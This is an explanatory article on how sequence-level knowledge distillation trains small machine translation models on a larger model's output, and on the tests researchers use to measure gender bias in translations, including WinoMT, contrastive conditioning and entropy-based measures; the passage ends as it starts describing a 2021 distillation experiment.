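# How sequence-level knowledge distillation can amplify gender bias in machine translation

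## Training a small translator on a large one's output

Sequence-level knowledge distillation, or SeqKD, trains one machine translation model, the student, on the translations of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually large and the student small. Developers use the method to get fast, compact translators that lose little quality. But the student can pick up the teacher's faults, such as a tendency to get people's gender wrong, for instance by giving a woman doctor the masculine title. *KD4MT* (de Gibert, Attieh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 105 papers on distillation in machine translation, lists amplified bias among the method's risks.

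Translation models normally learn from a parallel corpus, a large set of sentences in one language with human translations into another. Training adjusts the model to give each human translation a higher probability given its source sentence, as Jurafsky and Martin explain in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026). The trained model writes a translation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the source and the tokens already written. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence. The model therefore assigns some probability to every possible translation, and a separate procedure has to pick the one the user gets.

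### Beam search and the mode

Suppose a model has to translate "Thank you very much" into German, and suppose that every possible answer has two words. Its probabilities might look like this:

| Output | First word | Second word, given the first | Whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vielen Dank | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Danke schön | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Danke sehr | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Danke dir | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
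| Vielen + any other word | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The mode is the most likely complete output, here "Vielen Dank". Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely word at each step, misses it because it starts with "Danke" and then adds "schön", producing a translation with probability 0.24. Beam search avoids this by keeping several partial outputs. With a beam of two, it keeps both "Danke" and "Vielen" after the first step. At the second step it extends both, compares the products in the right-hand column and returns "Vielen Dank".

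Real models choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, so beam search drops nearly all partial translations and cannot return to them. It is still the standard procedure. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes how beam search tries to find the mode, the model's most probable translation, but often misses it.

### The three steps and the loss

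Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, introduced the method with a recipe of three steps:

1. Train the teacher on the parallel corpus in the ordinary way.
2. Run the teacher over the source sentences of that corpus with beam search, and keep the highest-scoring translation of each.
3. Train the student on the source sentences paired with the teacher's translations.

The second step produces a synthetic corpus that pairs the original source sentences with the teacher's translations instead of the human ones. The student is then trained on this corpus in the usual way.

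The recipe comes from a more ambitious objective. Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the data. For a source sentence s with the human translation y, the loss is −log p(y | s), where p is the probability that the model gives. It falls to zero as p approaches 1. In distillation the student should match the teacher instead, and ideally it would match the teacher's probabilities for all possible translations. With q for the teacher's probability and p for the student's, that loss is

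L = − Σₜ q(t | s) log p(t | s)

where the sum runs over every possible target sentence t. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Unfortunately nobody can compute it. Kim and Rush used a vocabulary of 50,000 words for English to German, and with that many words there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of length twenty alone.

Their way out was to pretend that the teacher puts all its probability on the mode. Every term of the sum then vanishes except one. Since finding the exact mode is also intractable, they used the output of beam search, ŷ, in its place:

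L ≈ − log p(ŷ | s)

This is the ordinary training loss with the teacher's sentence in place of the human one. In the toy example, the full loss would pull the student towards 0.38 for "Vielen Dank", 0.24 for "Danke schön" and so on down the table. But the approximate loss pulls it towards 1 for "Vielen Dank" and towards zero for the three versions with "Danke", which together held 60% of the teacher's probability. Rarer gendered forms may drop out of the synthetic corpus along with other less likely wordings, which is one possible explanation of amplified gender bias.

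Kim and Rush admitted that the mode, the teacher's single most probable translation, looks like a poor substitute for its whole distribution. They had expected a single output to account for much of the teacher's probability, but on English and German the greedy output accounted for only 1.3% on average, and the five best outputs of a beam search for 2.8%. They mentioned sampling translations from the teacher according to their probability as an alternative, but kept the mode because it worked well in practice.

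Kim and Rush (2016) argued that SeqKD works because a small model can concentrate its parameters on the region around the teacher's mode, its single most likely translation, instead of modelling the entire space of translations. Their measurements fit this explanation. After SeqKD, the student's greedy output held 16.9% of its probability on average, compared with 0.9% for a same-sized model trained on human translations. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) was more critical of the mode. In its experiments, the models' full distributions reproduced various statistics of the data well, but beam search output strayed from them. The most likely translations held so little probability that Eikema and Aziz called the mode "essentially arbitrary". A student trained on beam search output can therefore score well and still match the teacher's distribution poorly.

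### Word-level distillation

The older alternative, word-level distillation, keeps the human translation and adds the teacher's opinion about each word in it. For a human translation y, the loss is

L = − Σⱼ Σₖ q(k | s, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) log p(k | s, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

where j runs over the positions in the sentence and k over the vocabulary. At the first position of the toy example, the student would receive the teacher's 0.60 for "Danke" and 0.40 for "Vielen", and would learn to reproduce both. Less likely words keep their share. Kim and Rush also mixed this loss half and half with the ordinary one, so that their word-level student continued to learn directly from the human text.

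Word-level distillation needs the teacher's probabilities at every position and, in its usual form, a student with the same vocabulary, whereas SeqKD needs only the teacher's finished sentences. Attieh, Mickus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* that the methods also differ in when they use computation. SeqKD requires a large amount once, at the start, when the teacher translates the corpus, while word-level distillation has to run the teacher during the student's training or store its probabilities beforehand.

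### Why developers use SeqKD

The usual yardstick for a translation model is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100. It counts how many words and short word sequences in the output also occur in a human reference translation, and it penalises outputs that are too short. Kim and Rush had a teacher with 221 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and a student with 84 million. Translating from English to German with beam search, they got these scores:

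| Model | Parameters | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 221 million | 19.5 |
| Student, SeqKD | 84 million | 19.0 |
| Student, word-level distillation | 84 million | 17.7 |
| Same-size model, human translations only | 84 million | 17.6 |

The SeqKD student also did nearly as well without beam search, scoring 18.9. Without it, the student translated 1,051 words per second on a graphics processor, about ten times as fast as the teacher, which translated 102 with a beam of five. The student also ran on a Samsung smartphone, where the researchers could not open the teacher.

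Later students were much smaller relative to the models they matched. In *Accurate Knowledge Distillation with n-best Reranking*, Setiawan (2023) used a panel of other models to choose among the teacher's candidate translations. The resulting student had 68 million parameters and was about as accurate as a translation model with 4.7 billion. Setiawan also reports that most entries in recent translation competitions used some form of distillation.

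Another reason to use SeqKD is that companies offer many strong models only through an API, which returns text but gives no access to the model itself. SeqKD is the only common distillation method that works under these conditions, and de Gibert and colleagues list several projects that used it on closed GPT models. SeqKD also works without human translations of the student's training text, which is useful for languages that have few of them.

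In the same survey, word-level distillation and SeqKD account for 92% of the work, and SeqKD is especially popular. Only ten of the 105 papers present translation systems based on large language models, though training language models on other models' text follows the same pattern. In almost half of the papers, the teacher and the student are the same size, so the aim was not compression. Many of these researchers wanted the teacher's text because it is more regular than human translation and easier to learn from.

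A small student also doesn't always save resources. Attieh and colleagues added up the emissions from training the teacher, distilling the student and running it. When the server handled many sentences at once, as commercial systems commonly do, a student had to translate hundreds of millions or even billions of tokens before it saved as much in emissions as making it had produced. Their 16-million-parameter student for English to Icelandic did little better than a model of the same size trained on human translations.

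BLEU is a poor measure of gender errors. If a model writes "der Arzt" where the reference has "die Ärztin", only two words fail to match, and the score hardly changes in a test set of several thousand sentences. A student can therefore score within half a point of its teacher and still differ in how it translates references to women. De Gibert and colleagues recommend using COMET and ChrF alongside BLEU because they agree better with human judges, but these metrics also measure overall quality.

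### Why "doctor" forces a choice

Languages differ in what they require a speaker to specify. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "brother", for which Mandarin has one word for an older brother and another for a younger one. Gender can differ in the same way. English "doctor" can refer to anyone, while German uses "der Arzt" for a man and "die Ärztin" for a woman, changing both the article and the noun. German, Spanish and Italian have grammatical gender, which means that each noun belongs to a class such as masculine or feminine, and articles and adjectives have to agree with it. For nouns that refer to people, the class usually follows the person's gender. English shows gender mainly in pronouns, so a translator has to look for a "he" or "she" elsewhere in the sentence, and there may not be one.

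| English source | Cue to the doctor's gender | Faithful German noun |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor finished the shift. | None | Arzt or Ärztin |
| The doctor finished his shift. | Pronoun, in line with the stereotype | Arzt |
| The doctor finished her shift. | Pronoun, against the stereotype | Ärztin |

When nothing in a sentence indicates a person's gender, neither the masculine nor the feminine form is an error, and German writers have traditionally used the masculine. Bias shows only over many sentences, when a model writes the masculine "Arzt" (doctor) every time or nearly so. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) builds such sentences by replacing "he" and "she" with "they", and calls a model's preference for one gender in them its "Prior Bias".

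A clear gender cue makes one form right and the other wrong. Sentences in which the cue contradicts the stereotype are a better test of whether a model uses the cue than sentences in which the two agree. When the pronoun is "he", a model that ignored it and relied on the association of doctors with men would still correctly write "Arzt". *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) gives the example "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", where "her" identifies the doctor as a woman and leaves the nurse's gender open. A biased Spanish translation has "el doctor" and "la enfermera", a male doctor and a female nurse, which changes the sentence's meaning.

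The masculine default is the tendency to use masculine forms when the source gives no gender, or even when it indicates a woman. Stereotyping can also push a model towards the feminine. For example, Manna and colleagues show ChatGPT translating "housekeeper" into Italian as the feminine "la governante" although the pronoun was "he". Errors are worst for women in stereotypically male occupations, such as doctor and farmer, where both tendencies favour the masculine. When Manna and colleagues had Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, translate into Italian, it got the gender of women right in 39.5% of cases for stereotypically female occupations and 9.9% for stereotypically male ones. For men, the figures were 70.2% and 90.2% respectively. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) reports the same asymmetry in dedicated translation models, which often fail to use the feminine form of a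 stereotypically male occupation even when the pronoun is "she".

Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025), in *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, reviewed 133 papers and found masculine defaults in both older translation systems and large language models. They also note that someone who needs an accurate feminine translation has to spend more time and money on corrections. Most tests in this field recognise only masculine and feminine forms, so they reveal little about how models treat people who are neither men nor women.

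### Four meanings of "amplification"

Distillation amplifies gender bias if the student shows more of it than some baseline, and researchers have used at least four different baselines.

Researchers can measure amplification by comparing the student's output with the human translations or with its teacher's output. If women make up 30% of the doctors in the human translations and 15% of those in the student's output, the student has exaggerated an imbalance that was already there. A student that makes more gender errors than its teacher has added some of its own, but small models tend to be worse at many things, so the gap might have appeared without distillation.

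Comparing the student with a same-size model trained on human translations helps to separate the effect of the student's size from the effect of the teacher's output, because the two models differ only in their training text. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, used this baseline to study a different fault, the word-for-word reproduction of training data. Their students produced 3.4% more exact matches with the original training translations than the baseline models did, although the students had never trained directly on those translations. If a student made more gender errors than its teacher but fewer than the same-size baseline, its size would be the more likely cause.

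The remaining comparison is between the student and a model with equal BLEU. SeqKD usually raises a small model's BLEU, so a student and a same-size model differ in general quality as well as in training text, and one might expect the better translator to handle gender better too. Matching the models on BLEU shows whether the student makes more gender errors than its overall quality would suggest, though the matched models may differ in size.

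## How gender errors in translation are detected and scored

To compare a student with any of these baselines, researchers must count its gender errors. They have built automatic tests for this because one experiment may involve dozens of models that each translate thousands of sentences, which would take native speakers a long time to check. Such a test needs source sentences for which only one gender is correct, and a way to tell which gender the translation uses.

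### WinoMT

Stanovsky and colleagues built the standard test, WinoMT, by combining Winogender and WinoBias, two collections of English sentences that other researchers had written to test whether a program can work out whom a pronoun refers to. Each sentence mentions two people by their roles and uses a pronoun for one of them. *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky, 2020) gives two examples that differ only in their endings. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", "he" refers to the physician. If the sentence ends with "because he had good credentials", "he" refers to the secretary. A translator has to understand the situation to know whose gender the pronoun indicates.

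WinoMT has 3,888 sentences. The person under test is a man in 1,826 of them and a woman in 1,822, and the other 240 use a neutral pronoun. The occupation matches the stereotype about as often as it contradicts it, with US employment statistics defining the stereotypes. The set contains no reference translations. Instead, the scoring has four steps:

1. The model translates every sentence into, say, Spanish.
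2. An alignment program estimates which Spanish word corresponds to which English word, and so finds the translation of "doctor".
3. A morphological analyser, a program that identifies the grammatical features of words, determines whether the noun is masculine or feminine.
4. The researchers compare the result with the gender of the English pronoun.

Accuracy is the percentage of sentences in which the gender of the translated occupation noun matches the gender of the person it describes. Female accuracy covers only sentences about women, and male accuracy covers only sentences about men.

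Stanovsky and colleagues also calculate two gaps. The male-female gap, ΔG, is the model's F1 score for men minus its F1 score for women. F1 for men combines the share of men the model translated as men with the share of its masculine nouns that referred to men. The stereotype gap, ΔS, is the F1 score on sentences that match the stereotype minus the F1 score on sentences that contradict it. In 2019, Google Translate had an accuracy of 53.1% for Spanish, a male-female gap of 23.4 points and a stereotype gap of 21.3 points.

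To check the automatic scoring, two native speakers of each language marked the person's gender in 100 translations from each system. The automatic scoring agreed with 87% of their annotations on average, and with more than 85% for every system and language. The annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time, so the automatic scoring did nearly as well as a second person.

Some of the remaining errors come from the languages themselves. In ordinary Hebrew spelling, the words for a male and a female baker are identical. Polish has no common feminine noun for some occupations, and Kocmi and colleagues found 16 of these in their test, including "surgeon" and "engineer". A translator can still put *pani* ("Mrs") before the masculine noun, but the systems conveyed the feminine for these words only 1.5% of the time.

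In other translations, the programs find no gender at all. Kocmi and colleagues followed the usual practice and counted these as errors, because leaving them out would give each system a different test set. At first, 10–15% of the Czech and Polish sentences were unresolved. The researchers resolved most of them by listing the common translations of each occupation in all their grammatical forms. The analysis then matched human annotators 96.3% of the time for Czech and 98.8% for Polish. They had no such list for Russian, where about 13% of sentences stayed unresolved. Manna and colleagues had the same problem in 2026, with between 9% and 13% of translations unresolved for the language models they tested on Italian.

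Unresolved sentences are a particular problem for research on small student models. The Czech system with the lowest BLEU also had the most unresolved sentences, 248 compared with an average of 90. Weak models sometimes garble an occupation or leave it out, and WinoMT then counts this as a gender error.

WinoMT also checks only one of the two people in each sentence. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020), in *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, pointed out that a model can therefore score well by giving both people the pronoun's gender. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", the designer's gender is unknown, but a translation that makes both people women counts as correct. After they trained a model further on 388 simple sentences, balanced between men and women, its accuracy for German rose from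 60.1% to 82.3%, but it had also learned to apply the pronoun's gender to the second person, whose gender matched the pronoun 27.4 percentage points more often than before.

### Contrastive test sets

Word alignment and morphological analysis are error-prone because the model can word its translation in any way. A contrastive test set avoids both steps by fixing the translations in advance. Sennrich (2016), in *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?*, paired correct German translations with copies that each contained one error, such as an article of the wrong gender or a missing negation. The model under test only calculates the probability of each version given the English source, and passes if the correct one is more probable. For gender, one version might have "die Ärztin" and the other "den Arzt".

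Contrastive tests check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a translation with the correct gender than to one with the wrong gender. They require access to the model's probabilities, so outsiders cannot run them on commercial services that return only text. Researchers also have to write or generate new pairs of translations for every target language.

Another weakness is that the model might never produce either version. *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (2018), which applies the method to pronouns, limits its conclusions to whether the model gives the correct translation a higher probability than the wrong one. In one of Sennrich's examples, the human translation had an unusual word order, and the model gave a higher probability to the copy with a plural verb, although the subject was a single footballer. When the model translated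 the sentence itself, it used the normal word order and the correct verb.

Distilled models make this problem worse. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, trained three large teachers and used SeqKD to train a smaller student from each. They then tested for an error that translation models hardly ever make, replacing a random noun with *Ding* ("thing"), and for a real one, dropping the negative prefix *un-*. They ran each test twice, once with pairs based on human translations and once with pairs based on the output of commercial translation systems. The table shows how often the models preferred the correct version:

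| Error | Source of the pairs | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun replaced by *Ding* | Human translations | 99.1% | 94.7% |
| Noun replaced by *Ding* | Machine translations | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Missing *un-* | Human translations | 94.0% | 78.3% |
| Missing *un-* | Machine translations | 96.7% | 93.9% |

When tested on human translations, the students seem prone to an error that is very rare in their actual output. For the missing prefix, the gap between teachers and students is 15.7 points with human translations but only 2.8 with machine translations. The students had trained only on machine-written German, so their probabilities for human sentences poorly predicted what they would write. A contrastive gender test based on human translations could therefore show amplified bias that users of the student would never encounter.

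### Contrastive conditioning

The same two researchers developed a method that judges the model's own output. In *Contrastive Conditioning for Assessing Disambiguation in MT* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2021), the contrast is in the English source, and a second translation model, the evaluator, supplies the probabilities. The method has four steps:

1. The model under test translates the original sentence, for example "The assistant asked the doctor if she needs any help."
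2. The researchers make two copies of the English sentence, one with "the [female] doctor" and one with "the [male] doctor". Here the copy with "female" is correct, because it agrees with "she".
3. The evaluator calculates how likely the translation from step 1 is given each copy, as an average over all the tokens of the translation.
4. The researchers combine the two results into one score:

score = correct / (correct + incorrect)

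A score above 0.5 means that the translation fits the correct gender better than the wrong one. Vamvas and Sennrich illustrate this with German translations that they wrote themselves:

| Translation of "the doctor" | Given "female" (correct) | Given "male" (incorrect) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| die Ärztin (feminine) | .794 | .745 | .516 |
| den Arzt (masculine) | .765 | .814 | .484 |
| die ärztliche Fachperson (neutral, "medical professional") | .404 | .393 | .507 |
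| Left out | .610 | .607 | .501 |

For "Ärztin", the score is .794 / (.794 + .745) = .516, so the translation counts as correct. For "Arzt", it is .765 / (.765 + .814) = .484, which counts as an error. All the scores are close to 0.5 because the evaluator averages over the whole sentence, and only a few words depend on the doctor's gender.

The neutral wording is about equally likely whether the source has "female" or "male", so it scores about 0.5. The score therefore depends on whom the noun can refer to, while WinoMT's analyser uses the noun's grammatical gender. This gives the score an advantage with nouns such as *Wache* ("guard"), which is grammatically feminine but can refer to anyone. If a model uses *Wache* for a man, the analyser marks an error.

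The method also needs no list of acceptable translations. For example, the less common "Doktorin" scores .519, almost the same as "Ärztin". The method needs only the translated text from the model, so researchers can use it on commercial services.

#### Weighting by confidence

The simplest summary, the percentage of translations that score above 0.5, would count a neutral translation at 0.507 as much as a clear one, although a tiny change could push it below 0.5. Vamvas and Sennrich therefore give more weight to scores further from 0.5. Within each category, male or female, they rank the n translations by this distance, largest first, and weight each in proportion to n − rank.

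With four translations, the weights are 3, 2, 1 and 0. If only the third is wrong, plain accuracy is 75%, while weighted accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Ranking the two categories separately gives men and women equal weight in the total.

#### Agreement with people

For the validation, two language professionals per language judged up to 200 translations each, without knowing the automatic results. They had to decide whether the occupation noun conveyed the gender that the context implied, and to ignore any pronouns in the translation. The table shows how often each automatic method agreed with them:

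| Method | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| WinoMT's original analysis | 86.3% | 75.5% |
| Contrastive conditioning, unweighted | 92.7% | 72.7% |
| Contrastive conditioning, weighted | 97.6% | 78.2% |

Weighting reduces the influence of difficult translations, which accounts for part of the increase. The unweighted row is the fairer comparison with WinoMT, and there contrastive conditioning is clearly better for German but slightly worse for Russian.

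The Russian figures are hard to interpret because the two annotators barely agreed. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.20, compared with 0.95 for German. Russian uses masculine nouns, such as *vrach* ("doctor"), for people of any gender in many occupations. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, note that speakers may find the feminine alternative, *vrachikha*, rude. One annotator may therefore mark a masculine noun as an error when another accepts it. Results for German deserve more trust than results for Russian, whichever method produced them.

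Even the German annotations depend on the annotators and their instructions. Vamvas and Sennrich compared their annotations with those that Stanovsky and colleagues collected for the same translations, and agreement was only 0.27 for one annotator and 0.30 for the other.

The choice of evaluator had little effect on how translation models ranked. Vamvas and Sennrich ranked 27 models with several evaluators that differed in their random starting points. The rankings were almost identical for German (average correlation 0.99) and similar for Russian (0.88).

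The main experiments used a combination of strong existing models as the evaluator, and some of these models also served as teachers. The evaluator may therefore assign especially high probabilities to their students' wording. This effect should largely cancel out because the score compares two probabilities for the same translation, but evaluators from the same family could still miss the same errors.

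### Minimum accuracy

Measuring bias by the gap in accuracy between men and women can make a bad model look good. If one model gets the gender right for 90% of men and 60% of women, and another for 50% and 45%, the second has a gap of 5 points rather than 30, although it is less accurate for both.

On WinoMT, Stanovsky and colleagues measured a male-female gap of 2.6 points for an academic English–French model and 6.4 for Google Translate. The academic model was less biased by that measure, but it was also less accurate, at 49.4% compared with Google's 63.6%.

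The stereotype gap has the same weakness. A model that used the masculine for everyone would have a stereotype gap of zero. In the study by Kocmi and colleagues, one weak Polish system had a stereotype gap of only 4.3 points, compared with 27.6 for the most accurate system. The weak system scored 50.3 points higher on men than on women, so its accuracy had little room to vary with the stereotype.

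Vamvas and Sennrich use minimum accuracy, the lower of male accuracy and female accuracy. They connect it with the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which judges an arrangement by how the worst-off fare under it. A model cannot raise its minimum accuracy by translating men less accurately or by using feminine forms for everyone. In their experiments, female accuracy was always the lower of the two, so it was also the minimum accuracy.

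They also considered using the stereotype gap but decided against it after looking at their German training data. Among the more frequent half of the occupations, only "nurse" and "cleaner" appeared mostly in the feminine. American employment statistics class many more occupations as female, but the training data contained mainly masculine forms for those as well.

### SimpleGEN

A model may have low female accuracy on WinoMT either because it ignores the pronoun or because it fails to work out whom the pronoun refers to and falls back on the masculine. *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation* (Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) removes the second possibility with a test set called SimpleGEN. Its sentences are at most twelve tokens long and state the person's gender in a noun such as "lady" or "brother".

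The researchers wrote templates with slots, such as "My [relative] is a [occupation]", and filled them from word lists. The occupations come from the US Department of Labor's statistics on occupations in high demand. Combining the occupation's stereotype with the person's gender gives four groups:

| Stereotype of the occupation | Person | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Male | Man | My father is a mechanic. |
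| Male | Woman | My sister is a physician. |
| Female | Woman | My mother is a nurse. |
| Female | Man | My brother is a nanny. |

This design largely isolates the effect of the occupation. If a model translates "nurse" correctly for a mother but "physician" incorrectly for a sister, it can use the gender cue and produce a feminine noun, so the difference comes from the occupation.

The scoring uses a small dictionary of Spanish and German occupation nouns with their synonyms. For "That physician is a funny lady!", both "doctora" and "médica" are correct, and "médico" is incorrect. If the output has none of the listed forms, for example because the model wrote "medicación" ("medication"), it counts as inconclusive. WinoMT would count it as a gender error.

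Because the test is so simple, a correct translation that is missing from the dictionary counts as inconclusive too, and performance on a handful of short patterns may not carry over to ordinary text. The set also has more sentences about male-stereotyped occupations (814) than about female-stereotyped ones (518), which affects any average over the whole set. Renduchintala and colleagues used the set to measure the effects of speeding up translation models and found that gender accuracy fell much more steeply than BLEU.

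### Minimal-pair accuracy and prior bias

A correct translation may reflect a stereotype instead of the gender cue. For example, a model may use the masculine German "Arzt" for a doctor referred to as "he" only because it associates doctors with men. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* introduced minimal-pair accuracy to distinguish these cases. Each pair is two WinoMT sentences that differ only in the pronoun, and the model has to get both right. For a librarian, for example, the Italian must have the feminine "la bibliotecaria" with "she" and the masculine "il bibliotecario" with "he".

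A model that always uses masculine forms gets about 50% on ordinary accuracy but zero on minimal-pair accuracy, which counts a pair only if both halves are right. Minimal-pair accuracy can therefore never exceed minimum accuracy, the lower of male and female accuracy on the same sentences. OPUS-MT, an open English–Italian translation model, had an ordinary accuracy of 42.6% on WinoMT but got only 6.1% of the pairs right. In 82% of those pairs, the occupation was one that people associate with women, which fits the model's weakness with women in stereotypically male occupations.

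A failed pair shows that the model didn't follow the pronoun consistently, but not what it would have written without a gendered one. Manna and colleagues use their sentences with "they" to measure this as prior bias, the split between masculine and feminine nouns among the translations in which the analyser finds a gender. For Llama 2, the split was 85.3% masculine.

Prior bias has no correct value, so the result depends on the baseline researchers choose. One option is an even split between genders. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), which builds a version of WinoMT for translation from Basque, instead compares the output with official employment statistics. A model could match those statistics and still present every mechanic as a man, which some people would consider accurate and others a stereotype.

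Prior bias and minimal-pair accuracy both rely on WinoMT's alignment and morphological analysis, so errors in those steps affect both scores. Prior bias excludes unresolved translations, while minimal-pair accuracy counts a pair as wrong if either translation is unresolved.

### Uncertainty over many translations

All of these tests normally score one translation per sentence, usually the beam search output, which can hide a large difference between models. If one model gives the masculine form of "mechanic" a probability of 55% and another gives it 99%, beam search will probably return the masculine for both.

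Staliūnaitė and colleagues sample 128 translations of each sentence from the model and measure how much the translations vary. They hold that a model should be confident about gender when the source makes it clear and uncertain when the source leaves it open.

The simplest of their measures is gender entropy. If p is the share of translations with a feminine noun and the rest are masculine, it is

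H = − p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With 64 feminine and 64 masculine translations, H is at its maximum, about 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If all 128 have the same gender, H is zero.

The analysis relies mainly on a broader measure, similarity-sensitive entropy. A separate model rates how similar each translation is to the others on a scale from 0 to 1, and the entropy rises as the average similarity falls. This measure also captures gender in words other than the noun. In Russian, for example, OPUS-MT always used a masculine noun for a courier but sometimes used a feminine verb, so gender entropy was zero while similarity-sensitive entropy was 0.65.

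One example uses the sentence "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair" and its versions with "he" and "they". OPUS-MT's Spanish translations gave these results:

| Pronoun | Gender of "mechanic" in the 128 translations | Similarity-sensitive entropy |
|---|---|---|
| he | All masculine | 0.75 |
| she | 43 feminine, the rest mostly or all masculine | 1.64 |
| they | All masculine | 0.74 |

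The model's uncertainty was highest when the pronoun clearly identified the mechanic as a woman. When the sentence left the mechanic's gender unspecified, the model behaved as if the mechanic were a man.

To summarise this over many sentences, the researchers calculate relative entropy, the difference between the entropy for clear and for ambiguous sentences divided by their average:

ΔH = (H_clear − H_ambiguous) / ½(H_clear + H_ambiguous)

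A good model should be more uncertain about the ambiguous sentences, so its value should be negative. For Spanish, OPUS-MT had an average entropy of 1.23 on clear sentences and 1.12 on ambiguous ones, and its value was +0.09. The French models also had positive values, while the Ukrainian models had negative values despite translating worse overall. A model can therefore translate well and be accurate on clear sentences without being suitably uncertain about ambiguous ones.

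Entropy doesn't show whether a model's translations lean masculine or feminine. After the researchers applied a method for reducing bias to the Ukrainian model, all 128 translations of the ambiguous mechanic sentence were feminine, and the entropy fell. By their measure, this is more bias because the model had become fixed on the other gender, but the score alone wouldn't show that the bias had switched from masculine to feminine. Similarity-sensitive entropy also changes with differences in wording that have nothing to do with gender.

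Kim and Rush found that SeqKD concentrates a student's probability on fewer translations, so the student's entropy may be low for every kind of sentence. ΔH partly corrects for this by dividing by the average, but a researcher would still need the same-size baseline to tell whether distillation reduced the student's uncertainty about gender specifically or about everything.

### Neutral translations and people who are neither men nor women

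A translator who doesn't know a person's gender can often avoid stating it, for example by using the German "Fachperson". Most of the tests give no credit for this. WinoMT's analyser assigns such a noun its grammatical gender, and SimpleGEN's dictionary has only masculine and feminine forms. Contrastive conditioning gives a neutral translation a score near 0.5 and a low weight, but it does the same when the translation omits the person.

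*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) uses a large language model to classify each translation as gendered or neutral. A translation counts as neutral only if it avoids gender for every person it mentions. OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 92% of 1,000 translations overall and on 89% of the German ones. These figures are for whole sentences, so they don't show how well a model could identify the gender a translation gives to one particular person.

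Human annotation can be more exact. In *ConGA*, Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) label each person in an English sentence as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, and then label only the Italian words that show a gender. If a person labelled feminine in the English is masculine in the Italian, the translation is wrong. If a person labelled ambiguous is given either gender in the Italian, the translation has added information. They leave neutral Italian wording unlabelled, so it counts as neither an error nor an addition.

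The scheme also works on ordinary sentences with several gendered words. In one of its examples, an Italian translation uses a feminine adjective and then a masculine one for the same "you". But people have to label every sentence, so comparing many models is expensive.

Test sets contain few sentences with neutral pronouns, and evaluations often leave those out. Vamvas and Sennrich removed WinoMT's 240 neutral sentences, leaving 3,648, and Kocmi and colleagues excluded them for Czech and Polish. The tests that do use "they" treat it as a sign that the gender is unknown. Staliūnaitė and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study "they" as a pronoun for non-binary people.

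Gender-neutral translation is hard to score partly because many languages have no settled neutral forms to test for. Spanish speakers have proposed endings such as *-e* and *-x* in place of *-o* and *-a*, but usage varies between groups and changes over time. Saunders and colleagues worked around this by teaching their models an artificial placeholder, so that "the trainer" became "DEF entrenadorW_END" in Spanish. A user could then replace the placeholder with whichever form they preferred. With the placeholder, researchers can test whether a model keeps a third category apart from masculine and feminine. The test only works on models that have learned the placeholder, which an ordinary student trained on a teacher's translations has not.

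## Whether distilled translators are more biased, and than which models

The main evidence that distillation makes gender errors more common comes from a single experiment in Vamvas and Sennrich's 2021 paper, which introduced contrastive conditioning. They trained dozens of translation models, some on human translations and some on a teacher's output, and measured how often each conveyed the right gender for women and for men. They concluded that distilled models are more biased than other models with a similar BLEU. The appendix lists every model's scores, so readers can also compare distilled models with the teacher and with models of the same size, and those comparisons give different answers.

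### The models

The experiment covered translation from English into German and Russian. For each language, Vamvas and Sennrich trained three teachers on the parallel corpus of WMT19, the 2019 round of an annual translation competition, which has about 44 million sentence pairs for German and 38.5 million for Russian. The teachers for each language differed only in their random starting points, so the spread between them gives an idea of how much the results vary by chance.

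Each teacher then translated the English side of the corpus, and three students learned from its translations. The largest had 270 million parameters, like the teacher, and the others had 51 million and 18 million. The researchers also trained baselines with 51 and 18 million parameters on the human translations. The teacher served as the 270-million-parameter baseline, since it had also learned from human translations.

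They repeated the distillation with three stronger teachers per language, which a team at Facebook had built for the competition and published. These had the same architecture as the other teachers, but the Facebook team had filtered the training data more carefully, added sentence pairs by machine-translating text from the target language back into English, and finished with further training on text of the kind used in the competition. The students of these teachers went through none of these steps and learned only from the teachers' translations.

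This makes six teachers, 18 students and six baselines per language, or 30 models in total. For each model, the researchers kept the version with the highest BLEU on earlier test sets, as developers normally do, so gender accuracy did not affect the choice. They then measured BLEU on 1,997 news sentences, and used contrastive conditioning with its confidence weights to measure gender accuracy on WinoMT.

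The table gives the average of the three runs for each kind of model. For example, the Russian teachers trained from scratch had female accuracies of 13.7%, 21.3% and 24.5%, which average 19.8%.

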